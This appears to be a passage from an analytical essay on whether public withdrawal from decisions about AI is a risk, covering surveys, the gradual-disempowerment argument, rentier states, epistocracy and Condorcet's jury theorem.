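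The team questioned 2,991 of the same people again between December 2024 and January 2025. About 40% had read at least one article on automation or AI, and a quarter had looked for a political leader's position on it. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Such conversations count as participation only if they are meant to influence a collective decision, so the figure probably overstates participation. By then, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

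The experiment also predates AI's rise as a voting issue in 2026, as it ended the day before the 2024 presidential election. In all three countries, the main parties' election programmes and their leaders' Facebook posts barely mentioned AI and automation, so voters who cared about AI had little choice on the issue. By November 2026, the local ballot measures on data centres had given some voters a direct choice.

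### Does fear for jobs keep people away?

Another study links whether people take part to how they expect AI to affect work. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. According to Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, interviewers collected the answers in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

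Respondents leaned slightly towards thinking that AI replaces more jobs than it creates. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only 0.16 above the midpoint. In a sample this large, that difference is unlikely to be chance, but ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* overstates it by calling the average "well above" the midpoint.

Granulo and colleagues found that people who saw AI as replacing jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This held after controlling for political, social and technology-related differences between respondents. The survey does not show which came first, since people who have already lost faith in government may also expect the worst from new technology.

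Researchers ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant to see a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. Those who saw the future with net job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. Because the assignment was random, the difference was caused by the scenario. ScienceBlog reports that the British effect was "very large" by researchers' usual standards. Such labels describe how far apart two groups' answers are, not how many people would later behave differently.

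The study compared people who saw a forecast of job loss with people who saw a forecast of job creation, so it cannot show whether the first forecast discouraged people, the second encouraged them, or both. A group that saw neither would have helped separate these possibilities.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments measured people's willingness to participate, not whether they went on to attend meetings or vote. The University of Vienna press release *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* goes further than this evidence, stating that the more people fear job losses, the less they participate in political debates about technology. The petition experiment shows that stated intentions may predict little about behaviour, and that a short text's effects on policy views can vanish within two months.

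The two sets of experiments also produced opposite results on the effect of pessimism. In the petition experiment, people who read the pessimistic statement were almost four points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one. Granulo and colleagues found that people were less willing to engage after the bleaker scenario.

One possible explanation is that the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, which gave readers both a reason to worry and a policy to support, while a forecast of job losses gives them only the worry. In the calculus of voting, expecting to lose a job increases B, the benefit of a better policy, but losing trust in democracy reduces p, the chance that acting will achieve it. Willingness to act could therefore rise or fall, depending on which changes more. Neither team tested this explanation, and according to the University of Vienna release,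 the psychological mechanism needs further research.

Granulo and his co-authors suggest telling people that AI's effect on work is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. Their experiments support this advice only indirectly, because they changed which future people imagined, not whether people thought they had any say in it. The petition experiment suggests that people might become a little less willing to act if officials simply reassured them that AI would create jobs.

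### Are these real opinions?

Some people changed what they said they wanted after reading a few paragraphs from an invented politician. This raises an old problem for opinion research, which is that people's answers may not reflect stable opinions. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers of people interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, with no overall trend. Converse concluded that a minority held a stable opinion on this question and the rest were answering almost at random. He later called such answers "nonattitudes".

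One of his critics, the political scientist Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that much of the switching came from vague questions, which someone with a steady view might interpret differently each time. Either way, a poll percentage can look more definite than the opinions behind it.

There is plenty of reason to suspect nonattitudes about AI. Battiston and colleagues offered people three explanations of how large language models work, and only 24% correctly chose prediction techniques. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so many people had the wrong idea rather than no idea. When the team asked an open question about how automation and AI were affecting jobs, 30% of the answers amounted to "don't know". In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 17% of respondents were highly uncertain about AI's economic consequences, although about seven in ten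 had a fairly definite theory, whether good or bad.

Voters find it unusually hard to connect AI with a party. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which party would handle seven issues better, 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the others. The results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Only 13% volunteered to Quinnipiac's interviewers that the parties did not differ on AI. In the September poll that Labow reported, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, apparently because that was one of the options. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* likewise describes opinion on AI as unsettled and finds that answers vary with how the survey is framed.

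People can have worthwhile opinions about AI without knowing how a model works. They can have good reasons to object to an algorithm rejecting their job application, just as they can have good reasons to oppose a motorway without knowing how roads are built.

Random answers are also unlikely to explain majorities as large as those for regulation. Suppose that people with no opinion guess evenly between more regulation, less and about the same. Since only 12% told Navigator Research that they wanted less, the guessers could make up at most 36% of the sample, with 12 points going to each answer. Subtracting them would still leave 54% of the sample wanting more regulation, and only 10% wanting anything else or having no answer. However, people may not guess evenly. "More regulation" sounds prudent, so people who have never thought about it may tend to choose it.

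People's preferences about particular policies seem much less firm. In the petition experiment, reading any of the three statements, even the optimistic one that promised none of these policies, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. This suggests that prompting people to think about the subject made them approve of more policies, whatever argument they read.

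The surveys are decent evidence that most people are wary of AI and want somebody to control it, but poor evidence of which law they want. The two kinds of opinion suit different ways of taking part. A general worry is enough for a person to vote for a candidate who promises to be strict, but writing a useful comment on an agency's draft rule requires a view of that rule.

### Which reasons for staying away fit the evidence

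Public opinion about AI does not support the idea that people are absent from decisions because they are content. In particular, they seem unlikely to have left the decisions to those now in charge out of trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly.

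People seem willing to delegate decisions about AI. In Navigator Research's October survey, 48% of Americans chose independent experts outside government and the industry as one of the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 33% chose a new federal agency, and only 21% chose AI companies. This resembles stealth democracy, and if Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, the present distrust ought to draw people into politics. It may have done so over data centres. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 71% of Americans do not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres.

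Low external efficacy is plausible, but distrust alone doesn't establish it. Someone may doubt that the government can regulate AI because they think it is incompetent, rather than because they think it ignores people like them. The answers also follow party loyalty. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans lacking confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Much of this distrust is a judgement on whoever is president, and the party pattern could reverse after the next election.

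There is some evidence of resignation too. Most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI becomes part of their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*. Gold reported that voters in both parties think the public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Resigned people would hold both views, but these findings come from separate surveys, so they do not show that the same people hold both. People may also feel unable to keep AI out of their phones or workplaces without thinking that a vote or a petition would achieve nothing.

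The evidence that low internal efficacy leads people to withdraw is similarly thin. *Beyond the machine* suggests that people who doubt their ability to understand AI may also become detached from politics, but it does not measure this effect.

Rational ignorance fits the figures well. People know little about how AI works and worry about it, but they give more weight to prices, jobs and healthcare, much as Downs would have predicted of voters with limited time. The low number of signatures is also consistent with rational ignorance, but it is consistent with almost any other reason for not signing too, including tiredness at the end of a long questionnaire.

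The public's attitude to AI in general is probably not unreflective acceptance. In the February survey, 96% of respondents had heard at least a little about AI, and people who think it is moving too fast have noticed that something is happening. But they may still be unaware of particular decisions. For example, a patient who worries about AI may not know that the local hospital has begun using it to read scans.

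The surveys cover people's opinions of AI but hardly ever whether anyone has invited them to help decide about it, so they provide almost no evidence about exclusion. An AI version of the survey of non-attenders that Neblo and colleagues cited would help to distinguish people who turned down a chance to take part from those who never had one.

The surveys also do not show whether participation has fallen. That would require counts of the same acts over several years, such as letters to legislators about AI or attendance at hearings, and a decline would mean little if the number of opportunities had changed. The available evidence supports a more limited finding. Many people who want AI controlled take no visible action to achieve it, but large numbers object to a data centre when a local ballot gives them a simple way to do so.

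## The argument that public withdrawal is a major risk

People can stay out of a decision without anything going wrong. Hardly anyone helps to set safety standards for aircraft, and flying is very safe. To show that withdrawal from decisions about AI is a major risk, someone has to explain what could go wrong and how people's absence would contribute to it. The argument needs five premises:

1. Companies and governments are now making decisions about AI that have large effects and are hard to reverse.
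2. The people who make these decisions have interests that differ from the public's.
3. An engaged public would move the decisions towards its own interests.
4. When the public withdraws, organised interests (firms, associations and campaign groups with staff and money for influencing policy) fill the space.
5. Once the public has lost influence, it is hard to regain.

If all five claims are true, the public's absence leads to worse decisions that people cannot easily correct later. If decision-makers wanted the same things as everyone else, the public's absence would do little harm. If lost influence were easy to regain, people could wait for a scandal and then step in, much as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect. Whether participation improves decisions, and whether industry gains from the public's absence, depends on how legislatures and regulators behave. History and economics offer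 evidence on how lasting the decisions are, whose interests they serve and whether lost influence can return.

A separate claim is that governing people without their consent is wrong even if it turns out well. If one company wrote wise rules for every AI system in the world, people who had no say in them would still have a complaint. This claim does not rely on the five premises, and proof that experts make good decisions would not refute it. It also makes the reason for someone's absence matter. A person shut out of a hearing by officials never consented, but one who stays home because they trust the regulator arguably did. In the risk argument, the two absences are equally bad if they have the same effect on the decision.

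### Withdrawal as a risk factor

The argument is more plausible if it treats public withdrawal as a risk factor, a condition that makes other disasters more likely or worse, because low attendance at hearings cannot itself black out a city or start an epidemic. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the concept in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential risk factor as one that increases the probability of such a catastrophe, and a security factor as one that decreases it. The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters.

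Ord measures a risk factor by imagining the world without it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined a button that would prevent war between great powers for the next century, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he put the total risk at one in six, great-power war would account for about one in 60, far more than asteroids do. The shares of different factors need not add up to 100%, because removing one factor may also remove some of the danger that another contributes to.

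Some invented numbers show how withdrawal could work in the same way. Suppose a country is considering a law that requires safety tests before companies connect AI systems to its power grid. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophic failure is 2% with the law and 6% without it. The law has a 60% chance of passing if the public is engaged and a 30% chance if it has withdrawn. The overall chance of disaster is then:

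Engaged public: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6%

Withdrawn public: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.8%

Withdrawal makes the disaster a third more likely, although nobody's absence damages the grid. The increase of 1.2 points is the fall in the law's chance of passing (30%) multiplied by the protection the law gives (4 points). Other assumptions, equally invented, lead to very different results:

| Assumption | Risk with an engaged public | Risk with a withdrawn public | Effect of withdrawal |
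|---|---|---|---|
| The law works, and engagement doubles its chance of passing | 3.6% | 4.8% | +1.2 points |
| The law works, but engagement raises its chance only from 55% to 60% | 3.6% | 3.8% | +0.2 points |
| The law has no effect on safety | 6% | 6% | None |
| The law backfires and raises the risk to 8% | 7.2% | 6.6% | −0.6 points |

If the public wants a harmful law, the country is safer when people don't participate. Public withdrawal is therefore a risk factor only if participation would change policy for the better.

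The size of the underlying danger matters too. Raising a 10% risk by a tenth adds one percentage point, while doubling a risk of one in 10,000 adds only a hundredth of a point. Ord made a similar point about climate change. He thought it would matter most as a risk factor if it strained the institutions that deal with the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics.

He also called the whole idea dangerous. Almost anything people already value, such as better education, could count as a security factor, so they might relabel their existing work and neglect specific dangers that few others are working on. People could make the same mistake with public participation, because a campaigner could present nearly any democratic reform as protection against AI. A plausible mechanism is enough to call withdrawal a risk factor, but anyone who calls it a major one would have to show that it adds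 a lot of risk compared with other factors, such as rivalry between great powers.

### How large and lasting the decisions are

AI's effects could be enormous, but forecasts of their size vary widely. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a White House report with estimates of AI's impact on global GDP ranging from 1% to 45%. The low end would be a useful improvement in productivity, while the high end would transform most people's lives.

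Some decisions about AI are also much easier to reverse than others. A company can rewrite its chatbot's rules within weeks, and a council can lift a moratorium on data centres at a later meeting. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. Most decisions fall between these extremes and become harder to reverse over time, as Collingridge described. Ideas can become entrenched too. According to Principus, once people share a vision of what a technology is for, they struggle to explore other directions, and most of those affected were never consulted about it.

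A society can reverse some decisions, but too late to help the people who lived through them. British wages eventually reflected the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution, but *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes economic historians who say that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime. A worker who lost their trade at 30 could have died before conditions improved.

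Showing that a harm would be permanent requires much more proof than showing that it would be severe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone predicting an existential catastrophe must explain separately how a failure would start and spread, why nobody could stop it, and why society could not recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. The first premise is therefore sound for particular decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but too broad to describe AI policy in general.

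### Whose interests the decision-makers serve

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) is a prominent argument that the people who direct technology often have different interests from everyone else. It argues against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that whatever raises output per worker will also raise wages. The flaw is that employers hire according to what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), which can fall while output per worker rises.

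Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 shirts a day, and the owner installs machines that let two people make 200. Average output rises from 10 shirts per worker to 100. But a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to keep the other eight. They will do well only if the business expands enough to need them, other industries hire them, or the technology creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Johnson add the political condition that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains.

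The British cotton industry shows how mechanization can help workers and then ruin them. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that many former spinners joined them, and weaving prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Then factories adopted power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and that a smaller number of lower-paid factory workers eventually displaced several hundred thousand of them.

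The weavers had little power to resist. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the government prevented workers from bargaining collectively. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and the authorities broke up the demonstration by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The weavers' history is good evidence that factory owners and workers had different interests. But the weavers did protest, and they lost because the political system excluded them, so their case is poor evidence about apathy.

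Acemoglu and Johnson see a similar conflict today. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, they argue that large technology companies direct too much innovation towards automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. They want public pressure, regulation and incentives to encourage technologies that make workers more useful, but they do not want to ban automation. They also argue that people don't need expertise in AI to have a say in its direction.

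The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the TLS (2023), objected that it blames elites for too much. Acemoglu and Johnson had written that most medieval peasants gained little because a small elite took most of the additional output. Seabright replied that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, and that they fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because lords had restored feudalism. He argued that attributing every bad outcome to domination by elites makes it harder to choose the right remedy.

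Noah Smith, an economics blogger, criticises other parts of the history in Noahpinion's *Book review*. Garment workers in China and Bangladesh used later versions of the British textile machines, yet their wages rose quickly, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that they never thought the machines alone decided the outcome, and that these industries were hiring huge numbers of people to supply the world. But this answer weakens the political half of their theory, because Chinese workers had no free elections or independent unions. Workers can evidently gain without much political power if employers need enough of them.

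Smith also finds the book's definition of power nearly circular. The book defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so whoever gets a disputed loaf of bread must have had power. Even a company that persuades the public in an open debate about AI has power by this definition, but its success does not show that it overrode the public's interests.

Both critics undermine the idea that powerful people generally steer technology against everyone else. The risk argument requires only that, on some important decisions, the people in charge gain from an option whose harms fall mostly on others. For instance, an AI company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue but bears only part of the harm if criminals misuse the model. The company and the public still share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and the public is divided. As Seabright observes, almost every technology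 helps some groups of workers and replaces others, so an engaged public would not necessarily agree on what it wanted.

### How people could lose their influence for good

The claim that lost political influence is hard to regain is weak as a general rule, because people often get it back. By the end of the nineteenth century, most British men had the vote, although their grandfathers had been excluded. The claim is more serious if AI removes one of the main reasons governments have had to listen to the public.

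Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They start with why states pay attention to their citizens. Elections are one obvious reason, but states also need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without constant coercion. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

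AI could remove these forms of dependence one at a time. If AI systems did most of the work, a government would get more of its revenue from taxing AI profits and less from taxing people, so it would lose less money if its citizens were badly educated or unhappy. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would need fewer soldiers and police and could stop protests before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complex for citizens to challenge. Governments would be tempted to accept each change by the prospect of lower costs, more control or an advantage over rival states.

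Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for guidance on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the state would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters than it does now. The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of the profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more. If the government taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the public's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

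The mechanism is coherent, but it requires that a state no longer depend on its people's work and spending, which is not yet the case. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that pay for labour made up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A state that neglected its people's ability to work or buy things would still ruin itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Handing decisions to AI systems is not enough, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. For example, the loss is not permanent while voters can still remove the government and the government can still switch to human officials.

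The mechanism also does not clearly support the argument about withdrawal, because it holds that people lose influence when the state no longer needs them, which could happen even if every citizen voted and attended hearings. Withdrawal contributes to this loss only if people could use their current leverage to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to do so, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and more representative democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries would gain by evading them, and they doubt that giving citizens more direct control would be enough.

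### The comparison with oil-funded states

Some governments already depend less on their citizens than most. A rentier state gets much of its income from outside its own economy, typically by selling oil abroad. Scholars of the Middle East argued from the 1970s onwards that such governments are less accountable because they have little need to raise taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for governments funded by AI profits.

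In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reviews the evidence and finds that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. An analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich dictatorships might have been undemocratic even without oil, so Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to examine how each country changed as its resource income rose or fell. They found no general tendency for resources to block democracy, and concluded that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

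Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate when the comparison counted only larger producers. They also pointed out that the 53 states needed a comparison group, because many had become somewhat more democratic but countries without oil had progressed much further.

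They attribute the change to governments in developing countries nationalising the oil industry or negotiating better terms in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had captured most of the profits. This timing supports the comparison with AI, because it suggests that the harm comes from money reaching the state without passing through its citizens. It is not conclusive, because many of the richest oil states are in the Middle East and North Africa, so regional history may account for part of the pattern, and Ross acknowledges that scholars do not agree on the mechanism. He also finds no similar effect on democracy for most other minerals. There is decent evidence of a political curse from oil since about 1980, but not of a general curse from natural resources.

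The comparison with AI is imperfect. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so a state that automated those jobs would depend even less on its citizens. On the other hand, oil states sell mainly to foreigners, while many AI companies have large numbers of customers at home. If those customers lost their incomes, profits and tax revenue might fall too.

Oil wealth does not necessarily make citizens poor. Gulf governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services for their citizens, so Irwin and colleagues are wrong about the Gulf when they write that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence over how they are governed.

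### Whether rights can outlast economic leverage

A common reply is that people will still have political rights even if nobody needs their labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues, for example, that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls such confidence a "democracy fallacy". It argues that modern democracies fail to hold economic power to account because they were never designed to, so they will not control AI either.

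That pessimism is too sweeping, since the data-centre votes of November 2026 went against a wealthy industry. Retired people also have political influence without economic leverage. Most no longer work and are too old for military service, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Their position may be unusually secure, however, because workers expect to retire one day too.

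Voting rights and court rulings also depend on someone to enforce them. If a government cancelled an election, a court could order it to hold one, but officials would have to organise the vote and the police would have to refuse any order to stop it. People in those jobs can side with the court. An automated police force would do so only if its designers had built it to obey the law rather than the government of the day, and if nobody could secretly change it. Rights could survive for a long time in a highly automated state if people had secured control over its systems beforehand.

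The evidence on oil fits this reply fairly well. According to Ross, most studies find that oil's most robust effect is to keep dictatorships from becoming democracies, not to turn democracies into dictatorships. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, although its government still taxes its people heavily. If AI had a similar effect, people in established democracies might keep their rights after losing much of their economic leverage, but people who had lost those rights would struggle to win them back.

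This gives the fifth premise some support and makes timing important. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would protect public revenue, but its effect on people's influence would depend on the political terms, since citizens who live on state payments are vulnerable if the state can stop paying.

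### The defence of apathy

Some political theorists deny that widespread participation is desirable. The British political scientist W. H. Morris-Jones argued in *In Defence of Apathy* (1954) that a general duty to vote belongs to totalitarian thinking, which demands everyone's involvement, and has no place in a liberal democracy. He thought that people have other things to do, and that a tolerant society accepts that politics bores many of them. He also thought that the apathetic improve the tone of politics by counterbalancing fanatics. On this view, a campaign to make everyone care about AI could turn a technical problem into another angry partisan fight.

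Apathy can restrain fanatics by denying them an audience, but it also increases the weight of their votes. In a town with 1,000 eligible voters, 50 fanatics who always vote would cast about 6% of the votes if turnout were 80%, but half if it fell to 10%. The danger is greater at a public hearing, where a few dozen committed people can fill the room. Morris-Jones's defence of apathy also fits people who stay away because they are content, and the polls on AI suggest that most Americans are not. A distrustful public that stays away could suddenly become angry, so its absence is not a sign of the stability he had in mind.

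Another objection to the argument that public withdrawal is a major risk is that a democracy does not need everyone's attention all the time, and a small number of advocates may be able to represent an inattentive majority. Environmental groups read draft rules that their members will never see, and a specialist can write a better comment on AI testing than a thousand people who send copies of the same letter. If 2% of the public is enough to make officials behave well, the absence of the other 98% does little harm. The main danger would then be losing the last few advocates, and a fall in general interest from 60% to 40% might hardly matter.

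Advocates are only a partial substitute for public participation, because nobody elected them and they may not want what the majority wants. A group that depends on a few rich donors may take up those donors' concerns, and people who cannot follow the issue will not notice. Advocates also have more influence when officials believe the wider public might get involved. A legislator who is certain voters will never hear about a bill can ignore a campaign group that warns against it.

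How many people have to take part also depends on the decision. One resident was enough to bring the Saline appeal, but the ballot measures on data centres needed a majority of those who voted.

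## Whether wider participation leads to better decisions

Public withdrawal from these decisions is a risk factor only if participation would improve policy, and philosophers since Plato have doubted that it would. If most people know too little to judge AI, better-attended hearings or higher turnout could produce worse laws.

### The case for rule by the competent

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political theorist Robert Dahl considered Plato's view seriously but rejected it. He called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority who know more about the public good than others and are more committed to it. Dahl thought the United States had drifted into something like guardianship over nuclear weapons. A few officials and strategists made choices that could kill millions, while voters took little part.

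One argument for leaving decisions to expert guardians is that people already defer to skill elsewhere. Airline passengers don't vote on how to land, and patients don't vote on how a surgeon should operate. Governing a country is harder than landing a plane, and mistakes hurt more people, so it seems strange to demand less skill from those who do it. Guardians could still serve what people want, as a doctor serves a patient's wish to get well by knowing better than the patient how to achieve it.

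In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version, epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. He compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant because it dislikes him. Even a guilty defendant could fairly object to that punishment. Voters also impose their decisions on people who cannot escape them, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to competent decisions. He does not expect education to solve the problem because, as Downs showed, a single voter has little reason to become informed.

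Epistocracy could take fairly mild forms. Brennan considers giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or letting a council of experts veto laws but not make them. In a third scheme, everyone would vote and take a quiz, and statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if well informed. This is meant to answer the objection that people who pass a test would be richer and whiter than the population as a whole. Brennan does not claim to know that any of these would work, but he treats democracy as a tool that people should replace if they find a better one.

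In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) adds two arguments specific to AI: the technology develops faster than democracies deliberate, and exaggerated hopes and fears distort public beliefs about it.

The hardest practical problem for epistocracy is who would write the test. A governing party would gain by choosing questions its supporters can answer. On AI, many of the people best qualified to set the questions work for the companies the resulting laws would regulate.

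### The case for the many

Like Brennan, the political theorist Hélène Landemore judges political systems by the quality of their decisions, but she favors wider participation. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group is likely to make better decisions than a small group of cleverer people. People who think alike tend to get stuck at the same point, while someone with a different background may see a way past it. Nobody can know in advance whose perspective the next problem will require, so the safest policy is to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people to hold a discussion.

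Landemore draws on a result by the social scientist Scott Page, which applies when a group averages its members' estimates:

Group's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose an AI system will eliminate 100 jobs in a town, and two people guess 80 and 110. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. Their guesses are each 15 from the mean of 95, so the variance is 225. The group's squared error is 250 − 225 = 25, which matches the mean being off by 5 jobs, closer than either guess. If they had guessed 80 and 90 instead, each guess would have been as far off as before, but the mean would have been off by 15 jobs. The first pair did better because one guessed too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

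Variety alone does not make a group's estimate accurate. If a third person joined the first pair and guessed 1,000, the variance would rise greatly, but so would the average error, and the group's estimate would jump to almost 400. Landemore's argument therefore requires people to have some relevant understanding as well as different ways of thinking.

### Facts, acceptable risks and purposes

Both sides' arguments are easiest to apply where there is a correct answer, but many decisions about technology combine a question of fact with a question about what risk is acceptable or what the technology is for. When a hospital considers using AI to read scans, specialists can measure how many cancers the system misses. They have no comparable way to determine whether patients should accept a few more missed cancers in return for shorter waits, or whether the hospital should spend the savings on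 more doctors or lower bills.

Dahl rejected guardianship largely because political decisions require moral judgement as well as technical skill. A strategist may know what a missile can destroy, but that knowledge does not determine how many of its own citizens a country should put at risk to protect an ally. Dahl saw no reason to think that strategists had better moral judgement than other people. He accepted that people can delegate decisions to experts as long as they can withdraw that authority, as a patient can by dismissing a doctor.

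Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case where expertise necessarily took priority over public opinion. But only part of that decision was scientific. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but their training did not equip them to judge how much lost schooling was acceptable in exchange.

Some economists think experts can also largely settle which risks are acceptable, by studying the risks people choose to take. If each of 100,000 people would pay $79 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7.9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Using it lets governments base policy on ordinary people's preferences without asking them to vote. However, estimates for the same country can differ by a factor of two or more, and the figure leaves out some things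 people care about, such as who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for having many people decide questions of fact. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If that probability is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

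With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.166 + 0.408 = 57.5%

A majority of 101 voters is right when at least 51 of them are. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, the probability that exactly *k* are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. Adding these probabilities from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101 gives about 84%. The majority is more likely to be right than a single voter because individual mistakes cancel out.

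The effect is equally strong in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Shared errors weaken the result even when voters are better than chance on average. Suppose all 101 voters rely on the same news coverage. Three times out of four the coverage is sound, and each voter is right 60% of the time. Otherwise it is misleading, and each is right only 40% of the time. The average voter is still right 55% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time when the coverage is sound and 2% when it is misleading, or about 74% overall.

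| Number of voters | Majority right, each voter 55% and independent | Majority right, each voter 45% and independent | Majority right, each voter 55% on average but sharing a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

In the last column, even a million voters would be right no more than 75% of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong when the coverage misleads. An expert who is right 80% of the time would do worse than 101 independent voters but better than any number of voters who share that coverage. Much of the disagreement between Brennan and Landemore therefore depends on how independent people's mistakes are.

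The conditions are hard to meet for a new technology. Few people have direct experience of it, so they learn about it from the same films, headlines and company announcements. They may also do worse than chance, as Battiston and colleagues' respondents did when asked how large language models work. That question tested technical knowledge, but people may judge better when a decision concerns something familiar, such as whether an AI system has made it harder to reach their doctor.

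Experts can share blind spots too, because AI researchers read the same papers and many work for the same few companies. A panel of twenty specialists who all trained in one laboratory may hold far fewer than twenty independent opinions. The theorem also does not help when the two options benefit different people, because there may be no answer that is correct for everyone. A majority could vote for cheaper electricity even if it harms the minority who live beside the power station, and higher turnout would not make that fair.

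### Who takes part in practice

In Condorcet's theorem every voter takes part, but very few people attend public meetings, and those who speak are not a random sample. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, examined planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Massachusetts requires detailed minutes, and most of these places record speakers' names and addresses. The researchers coded every comment on proposals to build more than one home, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

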